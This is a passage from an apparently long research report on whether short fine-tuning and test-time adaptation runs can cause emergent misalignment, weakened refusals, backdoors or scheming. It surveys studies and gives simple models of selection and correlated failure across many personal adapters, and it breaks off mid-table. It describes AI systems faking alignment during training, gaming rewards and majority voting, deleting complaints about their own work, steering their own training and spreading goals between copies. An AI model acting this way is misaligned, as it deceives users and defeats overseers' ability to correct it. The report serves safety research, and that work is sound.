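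Emergent misalignment therefore mostly strengthens something already in the model, judged by the test of keeping the weights fixed. The clearest case of pure amplification comes from a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained, for internal use, to answer every request. It scored 7% on the misalignment questions before any further training, and about half of the misaligned answers recommended suicide to users who had asked ordinary questions about a personal problem. Fine-tuning on harmless data written by people raised the score to up to three times that level, almost entirely by making the kinds of misaligned answer the model already gave more frequent. The model did not learn this behaviour from the new data, so a person reading the data would have had no reason to expect it.

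A run could still create something new by attaching an old behaviour to a new trigger. Vetter and colleagues note that seemingly harmless datasets can implant backdoors, behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is present. The base model may be able to express the behaviour but never do so in response to that trigger, and tests of the base model would then miss the backdoor.

### Undoing the shift

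Another short run might undo the shift. The OpenAI team took the GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each (140 examples, though the paper gives 120), 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, left 0.5% of answers misaligned.

Some other kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice also kept writing insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. So training on unrelated good data can suppress the broad disposition while leaving more of the insecure coding in place.

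Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, warn that quick reversals can be misleading. They trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice, using rank-1 and rank-32 adapters. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and further risky training no longer affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the recovered model again.

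The OpenAI result came from a different model and different data, so it may well be correct. But an operator can't rely on a few good examples to repair a personal adapter the way they can rely on resetting it.

### Why a little data can be enough

The persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah proposed at Anthropic in February 2026, offers an explanation. On this view, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate the many kinds of writers and characters whose text it predicts. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is in effect the character users talk to. Fine-tuning on insecure code is evidence about what that character is like. People who knowingly hand over dangerous code tend to do other harmful things, so a model that learned this in pretraining will change in much more than how it writes code.

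Choosing between characters takes only enough data to tell them apart, while building one takes enough to specify everything it does. A simplified calculation shows the difference. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.1% that the Assistant is malicious, and each bad answer is five times as likely from a malicious character as from a careful one. After $n$ bad answers, Bayes' rule gives

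$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid n)}{P(\text{careful} \mid n)} = \frac{0.001}{0.999} \times 5^{n}$$

Four examples raise the probability to 38%, and six raise it to 94%.

Gradient descent doesn't perform this calculation, as the result above shows. After 6,000 bad answers, the calculated odds would be too extreme for 140 good ones to change, yet 35 steps of training on the good answers nearly eliminated the misalignment in GPT-4o. A likely reason is that the gradient shrinks once the model expects the text, so the later bad answers would have added little for the good ones to undo.

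The account has some direct support. After reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, o3-mini's written reasoning sometimes referred to a character other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy persona". But the Anthropic researchers are unsure how fully the account explains assistants' behavior.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think the persona explanation is misleading. They fine-tuned models on insecure code or bad advice, in twelve combinations of model and dataset, and tested them on 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations. They also measured how far each prompt's activations in the model before fine-tuning lay from the average for the training prompts. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness (−1 would be a perfect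 inverse relationship).

If fine-tuning had replaced the Assistant with an evil character, distance should have mattered much less. Li and colleagues checked this by telling four models to be evil in a system prompt. The correlation with distance averaged −0.08 for the prompted models, compared with −0.75 for the fine-tuned versions. The same content caused 52.5% less misalignment on average when Li and colleagues changed its format, for example from advice to code.

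These results are evidence against a single evil persona that takes over everywhere. They are much weaker evidence against the idea that short runs strengthen existing traits, because the distances come from the base model's own representations. Zhang and colleagues also found that activations from before the narrow training explained 20–50% of the variation in harmlessness between questions, and they attribute some of the rest to the training data. Vetter and colleagues' features produced different kinds of misbehaviour, from grandiose speeches about ruling the world to rigid moralising about gender. Most plausibly, a base model contains many undesirable traits, and a run strengthens the ones its data activates, mostly for requests that resemble that data.

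Anyone looking for changes in a personal adapter could start with the requests closest to the user's data, but would need to try several wordings of each question. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a question, the harmfulness of the answers varied by 51 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model.

### The same text without an update

If a text changes a model's behaviour when the model only reads it, the weight update can't be the whole cause. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put eight harmful answers about finance or extreme sports into the context of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, then asked it 64 questions from the usual misalignment tests. When the harmful answers appeared as documents to consult, the model gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. When the same text appeared as examples of how the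 assistant replies, that rate was 30 percentage points higher for finance and 32 points higher for sports. The rate for the finance examples was still 29% after the researchers removed every question close to money, health or physical risk.

The result depended on whether the prompt presented the text as behaviour to continue. Asking Gemini to continue the style of the documents raised the rate from zero to 68%. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap of about 11 points on finance, and several other current models showed none.

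For Gemini, at least, eight examples brought out the disposition without a gradient step, so it was already available in the model. The models that showed no gap might still change under training, which this experiment didn't test.

Li and colleagues compared three methods on four models. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average harmfulness score of 27.7 out of 100, eight evil answers in the context gave 17.5, and an instruction to be evil gave 49.9. Because the fine-tuning data and the context examples were different texts, we can't tell from these scores how much the weight update itself adds. But the methods also differed in which prompts drew the more harmful answers. With the eight examples, unlike with fine-tuning, these tended to be the prompts further from the insecure-code data. A weight update therefore has an effect that reading text in context doesn't, and that effect remains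 after the context is gone.

A model can treat a document in its context as evidence about the world, which seems to have protected Gemini. Next-token training doesn't distinguish evidence from text to imitate, so training on a harmful document might do more damage than reading it.

The one direct test is somewhat reassuring. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment. But when they had a model rewrite the same content as questions and answers, fine-tuning on it clearly shifted behaviour.

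It is less clear whether a short run needs model-written text to cause broad misalignment. Zhang and colleagues built two datasets from human answers to chemistry questions on a public question-and-answer site, to rule out traits passing from the model that wrote the training data. The most upvoted and the most downvoted answers both caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted ones caused more. The OpenAI team found that GPT-4o could give misaligned answers after only 5–10 steps on human-written data, but only when it had also become somewhat incoherent. They think this is a different effect.

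The question-and-answer form of the training text seems to matter more than who wrote it. If so, a run that trains on a novel, such as one in TTT-E2E, would be safer than a run that trains on an assistant's replies. The nightly adapter, the system that learns from a user's reactions, and any agent that trains on its own messages all train on replies.

### Refusals

A run can also weaken a model's refusals without adding any new disposition. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on as few as ten deliberately harmful examples could compromise refusals, and that ordinary instruction data could also weaken them.

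In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in Llama-2-chat-7B. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier to recognise, from the model's activations, harmful prompts paired with safe replies. After LoRA fine-tuning, the classifier's accuracy fell by more than 10% at every layer. The adapted model represented harmful requests differently, so those requests might no longer activate whatever normally triggers a refusal.

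They also derived why harmless data can do this. If harmless prompts partly activate the weights that handle dangerous ones, the gradient from the harmless prompts necessarily changes those weights, even if no part of the objective favours harmful answers. Their remedy is a fixed module that removes from the adapter's output the directions the base model uses for harmful prompts. The module is computed from about 300 such prompts with safe replies. Since it depends on the base model and not on the user, an operator could in principle compute it once and add it to every personal adapter.

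*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) measured how compliance with harmful requests changes with the length of training. Paul trained rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B on 200 pairs of answers with the labels swapped, so that training favoured the more harmful answer. Averaged over runs of 50 to 2,000 steps, these adapters complied with 26.6% of harmful requests, against 11.2% for adapters trained on the better answers. Compliance rose steadily with the number of steps and levelled off after about 1,000. Swapping the labels on pairs about helpfulness raised average compliance only to 15.3%, with no clear trend over steps, so what the adapters were trained to prefer mattered as well as how long they were trained.

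Training that rewards agreement instead of harm can also weaken refusals, as it did in the majority-voting runs of Khattar and colleagues that included ordinary instructions. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, 2026) and Feng, Qu and colleagues (*Adaptation or Poisoning?*, 2026) found that updating a model on prompts can weaken its refusals, by an amount that depends on the text.

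Weaker refusals and emergent misalignment are separate changes. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* points out that an emergently misaligned model can still refuse direct harmful requests while giving misaligned answers to harmless questions. Rao and colleagues saw little change in how their models responded to a standard set of harmful requests, even when the models were clearly misaligned elsewhere. Testing only refusals would therefore miss large changes in some models.

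### How adaptation runs compare

The table lists the experiments on dispositions alongside the adaptation methods described earlier. The last two rows give run sizes from the studies by Antonelli and colleagues and by Feng, Qu and colleagues. A dash marks a run without a comparable rank.

| Run | Training data | Gradient steps | Adapter rank | Change in dispositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice, four open models | 5,400 answers | About 338 | 32 | 17–35% misaligned answers |
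| Swapped harmlessness labels, Llama 3.2 3B | 200 pairs of answers | 50–2,000 | 8 | 27% harmful compliance, against 11% |
| Secure code to reverse misalignment, GPT-4o | About 140 answers | 35 | – | 0.1% misaligned answers left |
| One misaligned task, small synthetic model | One task in one domain | 8 | – | Behaviour spread to 15–18% of cases elsewhere |
| Harmful examples in context, Gemini | 8 answers | 0 | None | 30–32 points more misaligned answers |
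| TTT-E2E | A 128K-token document | 128 | None (12% of weights) | Not measured |
| Majority voting on mathematics and instructions | Unlabelled prompts | 350 | 64 | More harmful answers in five small models |
| TTT-Discover | 25,600 attempts at one problem | 50 | 32 | Not measured |
| One user's tweets or reviews | The user's own history | About 30 or 960 | 8 | Not measured |
| Nightly adapter | About 18,000 invented conversations | About 18,000 | 16 | Not measured |
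| Three tasks in sequence, small models | 1,500 examples | Under 100 | 8 | Worse arithmetic, probably from answering without working |
| Updates on one prompt, then a reset | One prompt or a few short texts | 1–10 | LoRA or all weights | Weaker refusals, depending on the text |
| Updates during one chat session | 11 prompts | 11 | 16 | Weaker refusals, depending on the text |

Personal adapters and test-time training use step counts and ranks well within the range that has changed models' dispositions, so their small size doesn't make them safe. But the rows also differ in ways that the numbers don't reflect.

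An adapter's rank is a poor guide to how strongly it changes the model, because the scaling factor $\alpha / r$ also matters. Rao and colleagues used $\alpha = 256$ at rank 1 and $\alpha = 64$ at rank 32, so the usual formula gives scaling factors of 256 and 2. Step counts are also hard to compare across studies, because one step might average over 16 examples or use a single prompt, and learning rates differ.

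The data differs more. In most of the bad-advice experiments, every answer was wrong, and the researchers had chosen the subject to cause misalignment. A person's old emails or coding sessions would contain a mixture. The OpenAI experiments with mixed data suggest that a few bad examples in a large harmless set would not cause visible misalignment. However, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. A personal adapter could likewise shift slightly towards a bad disposition without showing it in an ordinary test.

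Personal data can also be consistently one-sided, though in a different way from bad advice. A user who always rewards agreement gives the model a narrow, uniform training signal, which is closer to the 5,400 bad answers than a mixed inbox is. But flattery differs from the behaviour in these experiments, so they don't show how far it would spread from one subject to another.

The base models also differ. Most of these experiments used open models with fewer than 35 billion weights, while GPT-4o is an older model that OpenAI has since replaced. The eight harmful examples that changed Gemini did not affect several current models, so those models might also resist a short training run better. But models trained more thoroughly to refuse have more refusal behavior to lose when harmless updates disturb the weights that refusals depend on.

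## Whether short runs can select for scheming

The experiments on short runs measured traits that show in a model's answers, such as harmful advice or weaker refusals. Scheming is harder to detect this way, because a schemer gives the answers that training rewards. An adaptation run would select for scheming only if a model with hidden long-term aims scored better during the run than the same model without them.

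### The conditions for scheming in an adaptation run

Carlsmith's first condition, that the model understands that it is in training and what the training rewards, is probably the easiest to meet. Carlsmith expects this understanding by default in advanced systems that do real work on the public internet, because it helps with that work and the information is available. An adaptation run wouldn't have to teach it. A capable base model may already know from its pretraining text how LoRA works, and an agent could discover that its weights are changing by reading the settings of the software that runs it.

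The second condition is a goal that extends beyond the episode, so it matters where the episode ends. Carlsmith counts only the period whose consequences affect the gradients, which he calls the incentivized episode. In OpenClaw-RL, the system that learns from a user's replies, the judge scores each answer by the user's next message. On that description, the gradient for an answer reflects a single reaction, although the updated weights may last for months. A goal of keeping the user as a customer until next year would therefore extend beyond the episode, but a goal of pleasing them in the next message would not.

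A model could acquire such a goal in two ways. First, the goal might arise for reasons unrelated to training gaming. For example, a scientific assistant might come to want to understand as much of the universe as it can, and only later realise that good scores would help. Second, the updates might produce the goal because it leads to training gaming and so to higher scores, and only this counts as selection for scheming in the strict sense.

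The third condition is a belief that scoring well now will bring more power later. In the most common account, which Carlsmith calls goal-guarding, the model scores well so that training doesn't change its goals. This makes sense only if the goals survive training and later gain enough influence to justify the effort. A reset removes that prospect for any goal that arises during the run. If a coding agent acquires a new aim at ten o'clock and the software discards its adapter at noon, good scores can't preserve the aim past noon. The agent would have to act before then or leave something behind, such as a file. A new aim has much more time if the operator stores the adapter for one user.

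### How a schemer would score

A schemer competes with at least two kinds of model. An honest model does the task as its designer intended. A model with the rewarded habit does whatever earns the score, such as praising every essay, without reasoning about training. Selection favours scheming only if the schemer outscores both. The table compares them for each objective. These comparisons are inferences from how the objectives work, since none of the adaptation experiments described so far included a schemer.

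| Objective | Schemer against an honest model | Schemer against a model with the rewarded habit |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss on a fixed text | No better | No better |
| Next-token loss on the model's own text | No better on any single step | No better |
| Agreement with the majority | Better on hard questions, if the samples settle on one easy answer | No better |
| A user's satisfaction | Better wherever honesty displeases the user | Perhaps better in unfamiliar situations |
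| A program's score | Better if the program has a fault to exploit | Perhaps better if finding the fault takes reasoning about the program |

The next word in a novel is the same whatever the model reading it wants, so a schemer can only predict it as well as it is able, as an honest model does. If a schemer predicts a text exactly as an honest model would, its factor in the earlier calculation about a malicious character is 1 instead of 5, and multiplying by 1 any number of times changes nothing.

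Majority voting can be gamed. On the AIME problems, a typical honest attempt by the untrained Qwen model had only about a 17% chance of matching the most common answer. A model that understood the voting rule could always earn full reward by deliberately giving the same answer every time. But the small Llama model that kept answering 0 learned to do so through ordinary updates, and nothing suggests that it understood the rule.

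User satisfaction is the score that diverges most from honesty. Suppose someone asks whether their business plan is sound. An honest model lists three faults and gets a cool reply, while a schemer praises the plan and gets thanks. Carlsmith thinks advanced models trained on careless human feedback will by default pretend to be more aligned than they are, because such feedback rewards the pretence. But user satisfaction would equally reward a model that has merely learned to praise plans.

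A schemer might do better than the habit when the situation is new. If the user suddenly starts to prefer blunt criticism, a model that works out what the user wants can change at once, whereas a habit has to be unlearned. But a model that wants approval for its own sake can work this out just as well. The advantage comes from thinking about the score, and long-term aims add nothing to it. A schemer also has to reason about why good scores serve its distant goal and watch for opportunities to act on it, and Carlsmith suspects that this extra reasoning could noticeably hurt performance.

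### Which motives the updates favour

The behavioral selection model, which explains a model's motives by what training selects, leads to a similar comparison. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the original post, Mallen lists three kinds of motive that training could favour. Fitness-seekers want the reward, or continued influence over the model's behaviour, for its own sake. Schemers want that influence to pursue some other long-term goal. Kludges are bundles of narrower wants that happened to pay off in training, such as wanting to flatter the user. In the ideal case all three produce the same behaviour during training, so they get the same score.

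Other factors then decide which motive the model ends up with. In a short run, the most important is probably how much the model has to change to acquire each one. A chatbot that already flatters some people needs only a stronger version of that habit. Turning it into a schemer would require adding a distant goal and a chain of reasoning that connects the goal to the user's next message. A short run that rewards approval is therefore most likely to produce kludges.

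The difference would matter once the user gave the assistant more control, for example over an email account. An assistant with a flattering habit would probably keep flattering. One that wanted approval might also delete a complaint about its own work before the user saw it. A schemer would look for ways to use the account for its own aims. Mallen similarly argues that reward hacking is much more worrying in a model that coherently seeks reward than in one that has learned a set of tricks.

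Mallen also notes that the selection model leaves out how an AI's reflection on its own motives shapes them, and that this reflection might be their main cause.

### The case for concern

Reflection is central to Subramani and Arike's argument in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of posts that includes *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*. They expect capable agents to question their goals while they work, because planning often means asking whether a subgoal is worth pursuing. This questioning could extend to deeper goals in several situations. An agent trained to be both helpful and honest will meet cases where it can't be both, and may rank one above the other. It may also find human preferences unclear, or change its mind about the nature of something it values, such as consciousness. In each case it might replace a collection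 of ordinary values with a simpler, broader one, a change they call value systematization, following Richard Ngo.

Reflection could lead a model to the missing goal even if the reward does not encourage it. A broad value such as reducing suffering has no natural end date, so a model that adopts one has a goal that extends beyond any episode. In an ordinary chat, such a conclusion disappears when the chat ends, but a model that saves what it learned, in weights or in notes, can start the next session from it. Subramani and Arike acknowledge that other researchers disagree with them about how likely such reflection is, and they propose experiments on it but report none.

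A second part of the case concerns the training data. In central training, developers can filter the data and also mix in examples meant to keep the model aligned, but none of the adaptation methods described earlier adds such examples. Subramani and Arike also worry that tasks lasting weeks would put more pressure on a model to plan for distant outcomes. To counter this, they suggest giving a continually learning model a small amount of character training each day before it goes back into use. This would be easy to add to the nightly adapter, which already trains once a day on invented conversations.

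One-sided data could matter even if each example is only weakly suggestive. Suppose the homework assistant starts with a 0.1% probability of being a deceptive character, and each disguised answer is 1.1 times as likely to come from such a character as from an honest one. By the earlier calculation, 73 answers would bring the probability to about one half. Gradient descent doesn't follow this rule exactly. A character that hides homework for a student is also not yet a schemer, because it is serving the student's aims rather than its own.

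A third worry is that goals could pass between copies through shared notes or shared weight updates. Goals that involve influence over the future would spread best, since a model with such goals has a reason to pass them on. Separate personal adapters block the most direct route, because one user's update never reaches another user's model. But OpenClaw-RL worked fastest when three people shared a model, so operators have a practical reason to give up that separation.

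Subramani and Arike imagine a sequence in which an agent picks up a bad goal that is active only in some contexts, reflection turns it into a coherent long-term aim, and shared memory spreads it. Mallen goes further and thinks consistent adversarial misalignment in the near future would most plausibly arise when a largely benign AI's motives change during deployment. That claim is about AI systems that a company uses internally, which may work for long periods and keep what they learn, so it applies much less to a model that reads one document and then resets. Even a small chance of such a change in each run would matter across many runs, but the size of that chance is unknown.

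### The case against

Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that a somewhat better-than-human model with coherent goals and an understanding of its situation would be scheming after standard training on varied, long tasks. His main reason is that a very wide range of goals would lead a model to scheme, while the goals that would make it behave well for other reasons are much more specific. This argument is strongest when training is still forming a model's goals, but an adaptation run starts with a model whose goals, whatever they are, came from a far longer process.

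The updates would also have to build a schemer gradually, with each small change improving the score, but a partly formed long-term plan may not improve it at all. Carlsmith considers this a serious objection to the idea that training turns non-schemers into schemers because scheming scores well, although he doesn't think it rules the idea out. He compares the objection to the mistaken intuition that eyes could not have evolved.

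A simplified model of reinforcement learning shows how much the starting point matters. Let $q$ be the share of attempts that a scheming motive drives, $z$ the log-odds of $q$, and $R_s$ and $R_o$ the average rewards with and without that motive. A step of size $\eta$ then changes $z$ by

$$\Delta z = \eta \, q \, (1 - q) \, (R_s - R_o)$$

Suppose the motive drives one attempt in 10,000 and raises the reward by 0.1, and that $\eta$ is 1. After 350 steps, the length of the mixed majority-voting runs, $q$ rises from 0.0100% to about 0.01004%. If the motive drove half the attempts at the start, the same run would raise $q$ to about 97%. A short run with this kind of reward can therefore greatly strengthen a motive that is already common, but it has almost no effect on a rare one.

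The calculation relies on averages, and a lucky sample could have a larger effect. If the only successful attempt in a group of 64 came from a schemer, GRPO would give it a very large advantage. The update would then strengthen everything that contributed to that attempt, including the exploit it used, which is likely to recur in later attempts whether or not the scheming motive does.

Low rank gives less protection than it seems to, since even a rank-1 adapter was enough to cause emergent misalignment. If the base model can represent a scheming character, as any model trained on enough fiction probably can, a small adapter might make that character more active. But the training data would have to favour a schemer over an aligned model, and it can't, because both behave well in training.

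The common starting point and the resets help more. Every run begins from a model its developer has tested, and the model can change only a limited amount in a few hundred steps. A reset then discards whatever it learned. Subramani and Arike also think it somewhat unlikely that AI companies will publicly release models whose updates are both unlimited and unreadable, although they expect open-source versions once the technology is common.

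One disadvantage of short runs is that they do less to remove goals that reach beyond the episode. In central training, such a goal loses reward whenever it leads the model to sacrifice its present score for a later benefit, and Carlsmith expects this to remove some of these goals. A few hundred steps of adaptation apply very little of that correction, so if a long-term goal enters by some other route, such as reflection, the run will probably leave it in place.

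### Outer loops and control over future inputs

The discussion so far concerns updates made during the run. An outer loop can reward different behavior because it may score the model's performance after many inner steps. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests the effect of adding such a loop to learners whose outputs can change their later inputs.

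In the main test, each agent played a game against its own past self. The agent could cooperate or defect in each round, and its reward also depended on its choice in the previous round.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current round's reward and subtracts 1 from the next round's. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the learning rule to count only the current reward, so they intended the agent to always defect. Cooperation would mean that the agent had begun to give up current reward to improve its future rounds.

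With the basic learning rule alone, agents almost never learned to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically overwrites the weakest 20% with copies of the strongest 20%. Agents in large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when the copying happened frequently. The reward in each round had not changed, but the copying kept the learners that were doing well at the time of comparison, which tended to be those that had cooperated just before.

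In a second test, each learner predicted two random numbers that averaged zero, so the best honest prediction was zero for both. If it predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stopped varying in the next round, which made that round easier. This false prediction added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round. Basic learners predicted honestly, but large populations with the outer loop often learned to make the false prediction.

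Cooperation also emerged when the outer loop used ordinary reinforcement learning, rather than population-based training, to raise the total reward over several rounds. Some agents cooperated with no outer loop. These agents used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. Ten of 30 cooperated when Krueger and colleagues gave them an artificial memory and a favourable first round, but without that start they always defected.

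Krueger and colleagues' last experiment simulated a news recommender with ten kinds of user and ten kinds of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Adding the outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users more. Among learners over 60% accurate, those with the outer loop had changed their users more than equally accurate learners without it. The researchers built the possibility of influence into the simulation, so the result concerns how strongly a learner uses it, and real users may respond differently.

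None of these learners schemed. In the game, the agent's whole policy was a single number, so it couldn't have awareness or aims. In Carlsmith's terms, the outer loop lengthened the incentivized episode, so an agent that cooperated was responding to something the training as a whole rewarded. But he also expects goals beyond the episode to be more likely in models trained for long-term results. If training like this led to scheming, it would be through that tendency, which Krueger and colleagues didn't test.

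TTT-E2E has an outer loop but lacks the feature that made cooperation beneficial. The model trains on existing web pages and books, so its predictions can't change the text that follows. It can influence only its own later weights, and a starting point that leads to useful updates on early batches lowers the loss on later ones. In principle, the outer loop could trade a worse prediction early in a text for a better update later. Tandon and colleagues found no sign of this, since the model's lead over full attention was largest for the early tokens.

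The horizon of this loop is one text, because each training text starts again from the same weights and success on one can't depend on what the model did in another. The researchers excluded documents shorter than 8,000 tokens partly to avoid resetting the weights between documents packed into one training sequence. Packing short documents together without resets would have let updates on one document affect the score on the next, accidentally lengthening the episode.

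However, one of Carlsmith's reassurances doesn't apply to TTT-E2E. He expects outer loops to apply much weaker selection than gradient descent does, as in keeping the best of a thousand game-playing agents. The outer loop in TTT-E2E is itself gradient descent, on up to 164 billion tokens, and it influences the model far more than the 128 steps that follow at test time. If a later version of the outer loop's objective rewarded control over future inputs, that incentive would be strong.

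After release, TTT-E2E does train on text it can influence, because it takes gradient steps on its own long answers. These inner steps don't reward it for steering that text, and the outer loop can't either, because it has finished by then. But the outer loop prepared the weights using text written by others, so it doesn't show how those weights will respond to the model's own text.

Tandon and colleagues suggest that future versions of the model could write their own training text at test time, for example a filtered or rephrased copy of what they have just read. This would bring the design closer to Krueger's experiments. If the outer loop still scored predictions of the original document, it would reward text that helps predict that document, as intended. If it instead scored predictions of the model's own text, it would reward writing that is easy to predict. The simplest such text is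 one word repeated forever, which a model could find without having any aims.

Personal assistants come closest to the conditions that Krueger and colleagues created. The assistant's replies affect what the user asks for and expects next, and the user's reactions supply the training signal. Personal assistants lack a loop that compares results over months, but ordinary product decisions could supply one. Suppose an operator tries twenty ways of adapting its assistant and keeps the one whose users are most satisfied after half a year. That comparison favours methods that help people well, but it equally favours methods that make users easier to please or drive away the demanding ones. Choosing once among twenty methods is weak selection, but it would become stronger if the operator automatically repeated the process and fed the results into the shared starting weights.

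Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that it can't benefit from its own earlier influence. This removed most of the unwanted behaviour in the two simple tests, though up to 20% cooperation remained in one setting with few learners, and it did not work in the news recommender. It is hardly an option for a personal adapter, because moving the adapter to another user would defeat its purpose. An operator could instead score the shared starting weights only on short, separate sessions with different people.

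### Adapting a base model that already schemes

If the base model schemes before any adaptation, the first two conditions are already met in every run, and selection doesn't need to produce scheming. A schemer behaves well when it expects training to respond to its behavior, so the updates would correct little. The simplified reinforcement learning formula gives the same result, because a motive that doesn't affect the reward doesn't become rarer.

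Resets protect users from goals that arise during a run, but they would also help a scheming base model by restoring its goals exactly. The model therefore wouldn't need to guard its goals against changes during the run. Next-token training would also pose little threat to those goals, because a model that already predicts the text well receives small gradients.

A stored adapter is riskier for the schemer. Carlsmith points out that training continues to change a model after it begins to game the score, and that its goals might drift, since any long-term goal would motivate the same good behaviour. Thousands of personal adapters could therefore carry slightly different versions of the original goal. This would weaken the schemer's reason to cooperate with training, unless the copies still had similar goals. Carlsmith takes that possibility seriously, because AIs with similar values could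 work towards the same end without each having to protect its own goals. Copies that differ only by a small adapter seem especially likely to have similar values.

Adaptation might also give a scheming model some control over its own training. In the OpenClaw-RL experiments with personal agents, a copy of the model that wrote the answers also judged the user's reactions and wrote the hints. If that model schemed, the same aims would influence both the answers and the scores. In *A continual learning misalignment story* (2026), which is fiction and not evidence that this would happen, models that score their own work learn over several years to give judgments that don't alarm the people who read them. Deliberately steering one's own updates seems difficult, as Carlsmith notes of similar strategies, but a separate model that never trains on the user's data would still be a safer judge.

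An agent that trains on its own messages has a simpler opportunity, because it can repeatedly state its aims in text that will shape its weights. Wang and colleagues' remedy for stuck agents would limit this, as would a reset after each task.

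## Many small runs compared with one central run

If central training leaves a model with a bad disposition, every user gets it. A personal adaptation run that goes wrong affects only one user, but a popular product could perform a million such runs. Even if the two arrangements harm the same number of people on average, one can be far more dangerous, depending on whether the personal runs fail together and how many bad copies it takes to do serious damage.

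### The same average, a different spread

Suppose a product has $N$ users with one adaptation run each, and every run has a probability $p$ of ending with a bad disposition. The expected number of affected users is $Np$. If the company instead trains one model centrally, with the same probability $p$ of a bad disposition, and gives it to everyone, the fault reaches either all $N$ users or none of them, and the expected number is still $Np$. With a million users and a $p$ of 1 in 10,000, the expected number is 100 in both cases.

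Let $K$ be the number of affected users and $\rho$ the correlation between any two runs, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always share the same outcome. Each run contributes $p(1-p)$ to the variance of $K$. Each run also forms a pair with every other run, and these pairings contribute $\rho \, p(1-p)$ apiece, counted once from each side. The total is

$$\mathrm{Var}(K) = N p (1-p) \left[ 1 + (N-1)\rho \right]$$

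The standard deviation is the square root of this.

| Arrangement | Correlation | Expected users affected | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs that fail independently | 0 | 100 | about 10 |
| Separate runs with a weak common cause | 0.01 | 100 | about 1,000 |
| One central run for everyone | 1 | 100 | about 10,000 |

With independent runs, the number of affected users will almost always be between 70 and 130. With a central run, it will be zero in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 and a million in the remaining case.

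Across a million runs, a correlation of 0.01 makes the standard deviation of the number of copies that go wrong a hundred times larger than it would be for independent runs. If one user's copy has gone wrong, the chance that another given user's copy has also gone wrong is about 1%, compared with the usual 0.01%. Each pair of runs adds only a little to the variance, but a million runs form about 500 billion pairs.

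A hidden weakness in the update method could make failures correlated across users' runs. Suppose there is about a 1% chance that the weakness exists, and that about 1% of runs go wrong if it does and none do if it doesn't. Each run then has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong. With a million users and one run each, there is about a 99% chance that no user has a problem and a 1% chance that about 10,000 do.

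### How the harm depends on the number of bad copies

Some harms add up. If a bad copy gives its user poor financial advice, two bad copies do about twice the damage. For such harms, only the expected number of affected users matters, so the two arrangements are equally bad on average.

Other harms need only one bad copy, as when an agent publishes confidential material that nobody can recall. The chance that at least one of $N$ independent runs goes wrong is

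$$1 - (1-p)^N \approx 1 - e^{-Np}$$

If each run independently has a one-in-a-million chance $p$ of causing a given harm, a million runs have a 63% chance of causing it at least once. That is over 600,000 times the chance from one central run with the same $p$.

The comparison reverses when many copies have to go wrong at once, for example if assistants could only defraud a payment system by acting together. The table gives the chance of reaching different thresholds with a million users and a $p$ of 1 in 10,000. The middle column assumes the hidden weakness described above.

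| Bad copies needed | Independent runs | Runs with a possible shared weakness | One central run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | below $10^{-600}$ | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | practically zero | practically zero | 0.01% |

If small runs fail independently, they are almost certain not to cause a harm that takes a thousand bad copies, but even a small correlation between them removes that protection. In the middle row, runs that may share a weakness are about a hundred times more likely to cause the harm than a central run, because the weakness is a hundred times more likely than a bad central run and affects enough users to pass the threshold. An operator therefore can't count on weakly correlated runs being safer than a central one, although only a central run could plausibly affect 100,000 users in this example.

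The calculation also assumes that any thousand bad copies would work together. A central run produces identical copies, which would share any goals they had. Copies that went bad separately might have little in common. One might flatter its user while another ignores instructions to stop, and a thousand such copies would cause trouble for their own users without acting together. Copies that went bad through a shared weakness are more likely to have the same fault.

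Some harms also depend on who the user is. If only ten of the million users want help with a weapon, a weakened refusal matters only in those ten copies. With a $p$ of 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one of the ten copies has weakened refusals is about 0.1% with independent runs, compared with 0.01% for a central run. But those ten people supply their own training data and could deliberately try to weaken the refusals, so their $p$ is probably much higher than the average.

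### The break-even probability

A short run and a long central run are unlikely to have the same probability of going wrong. Suppose the central run's probability, $P$, is 1 in 10,000. The question is then how likely each independent adaptation run would have to be to go wrong for a million of them together to carry the same risk.

| Kind of harm | Break-even $p$ for one adaptation run |
|---|---|
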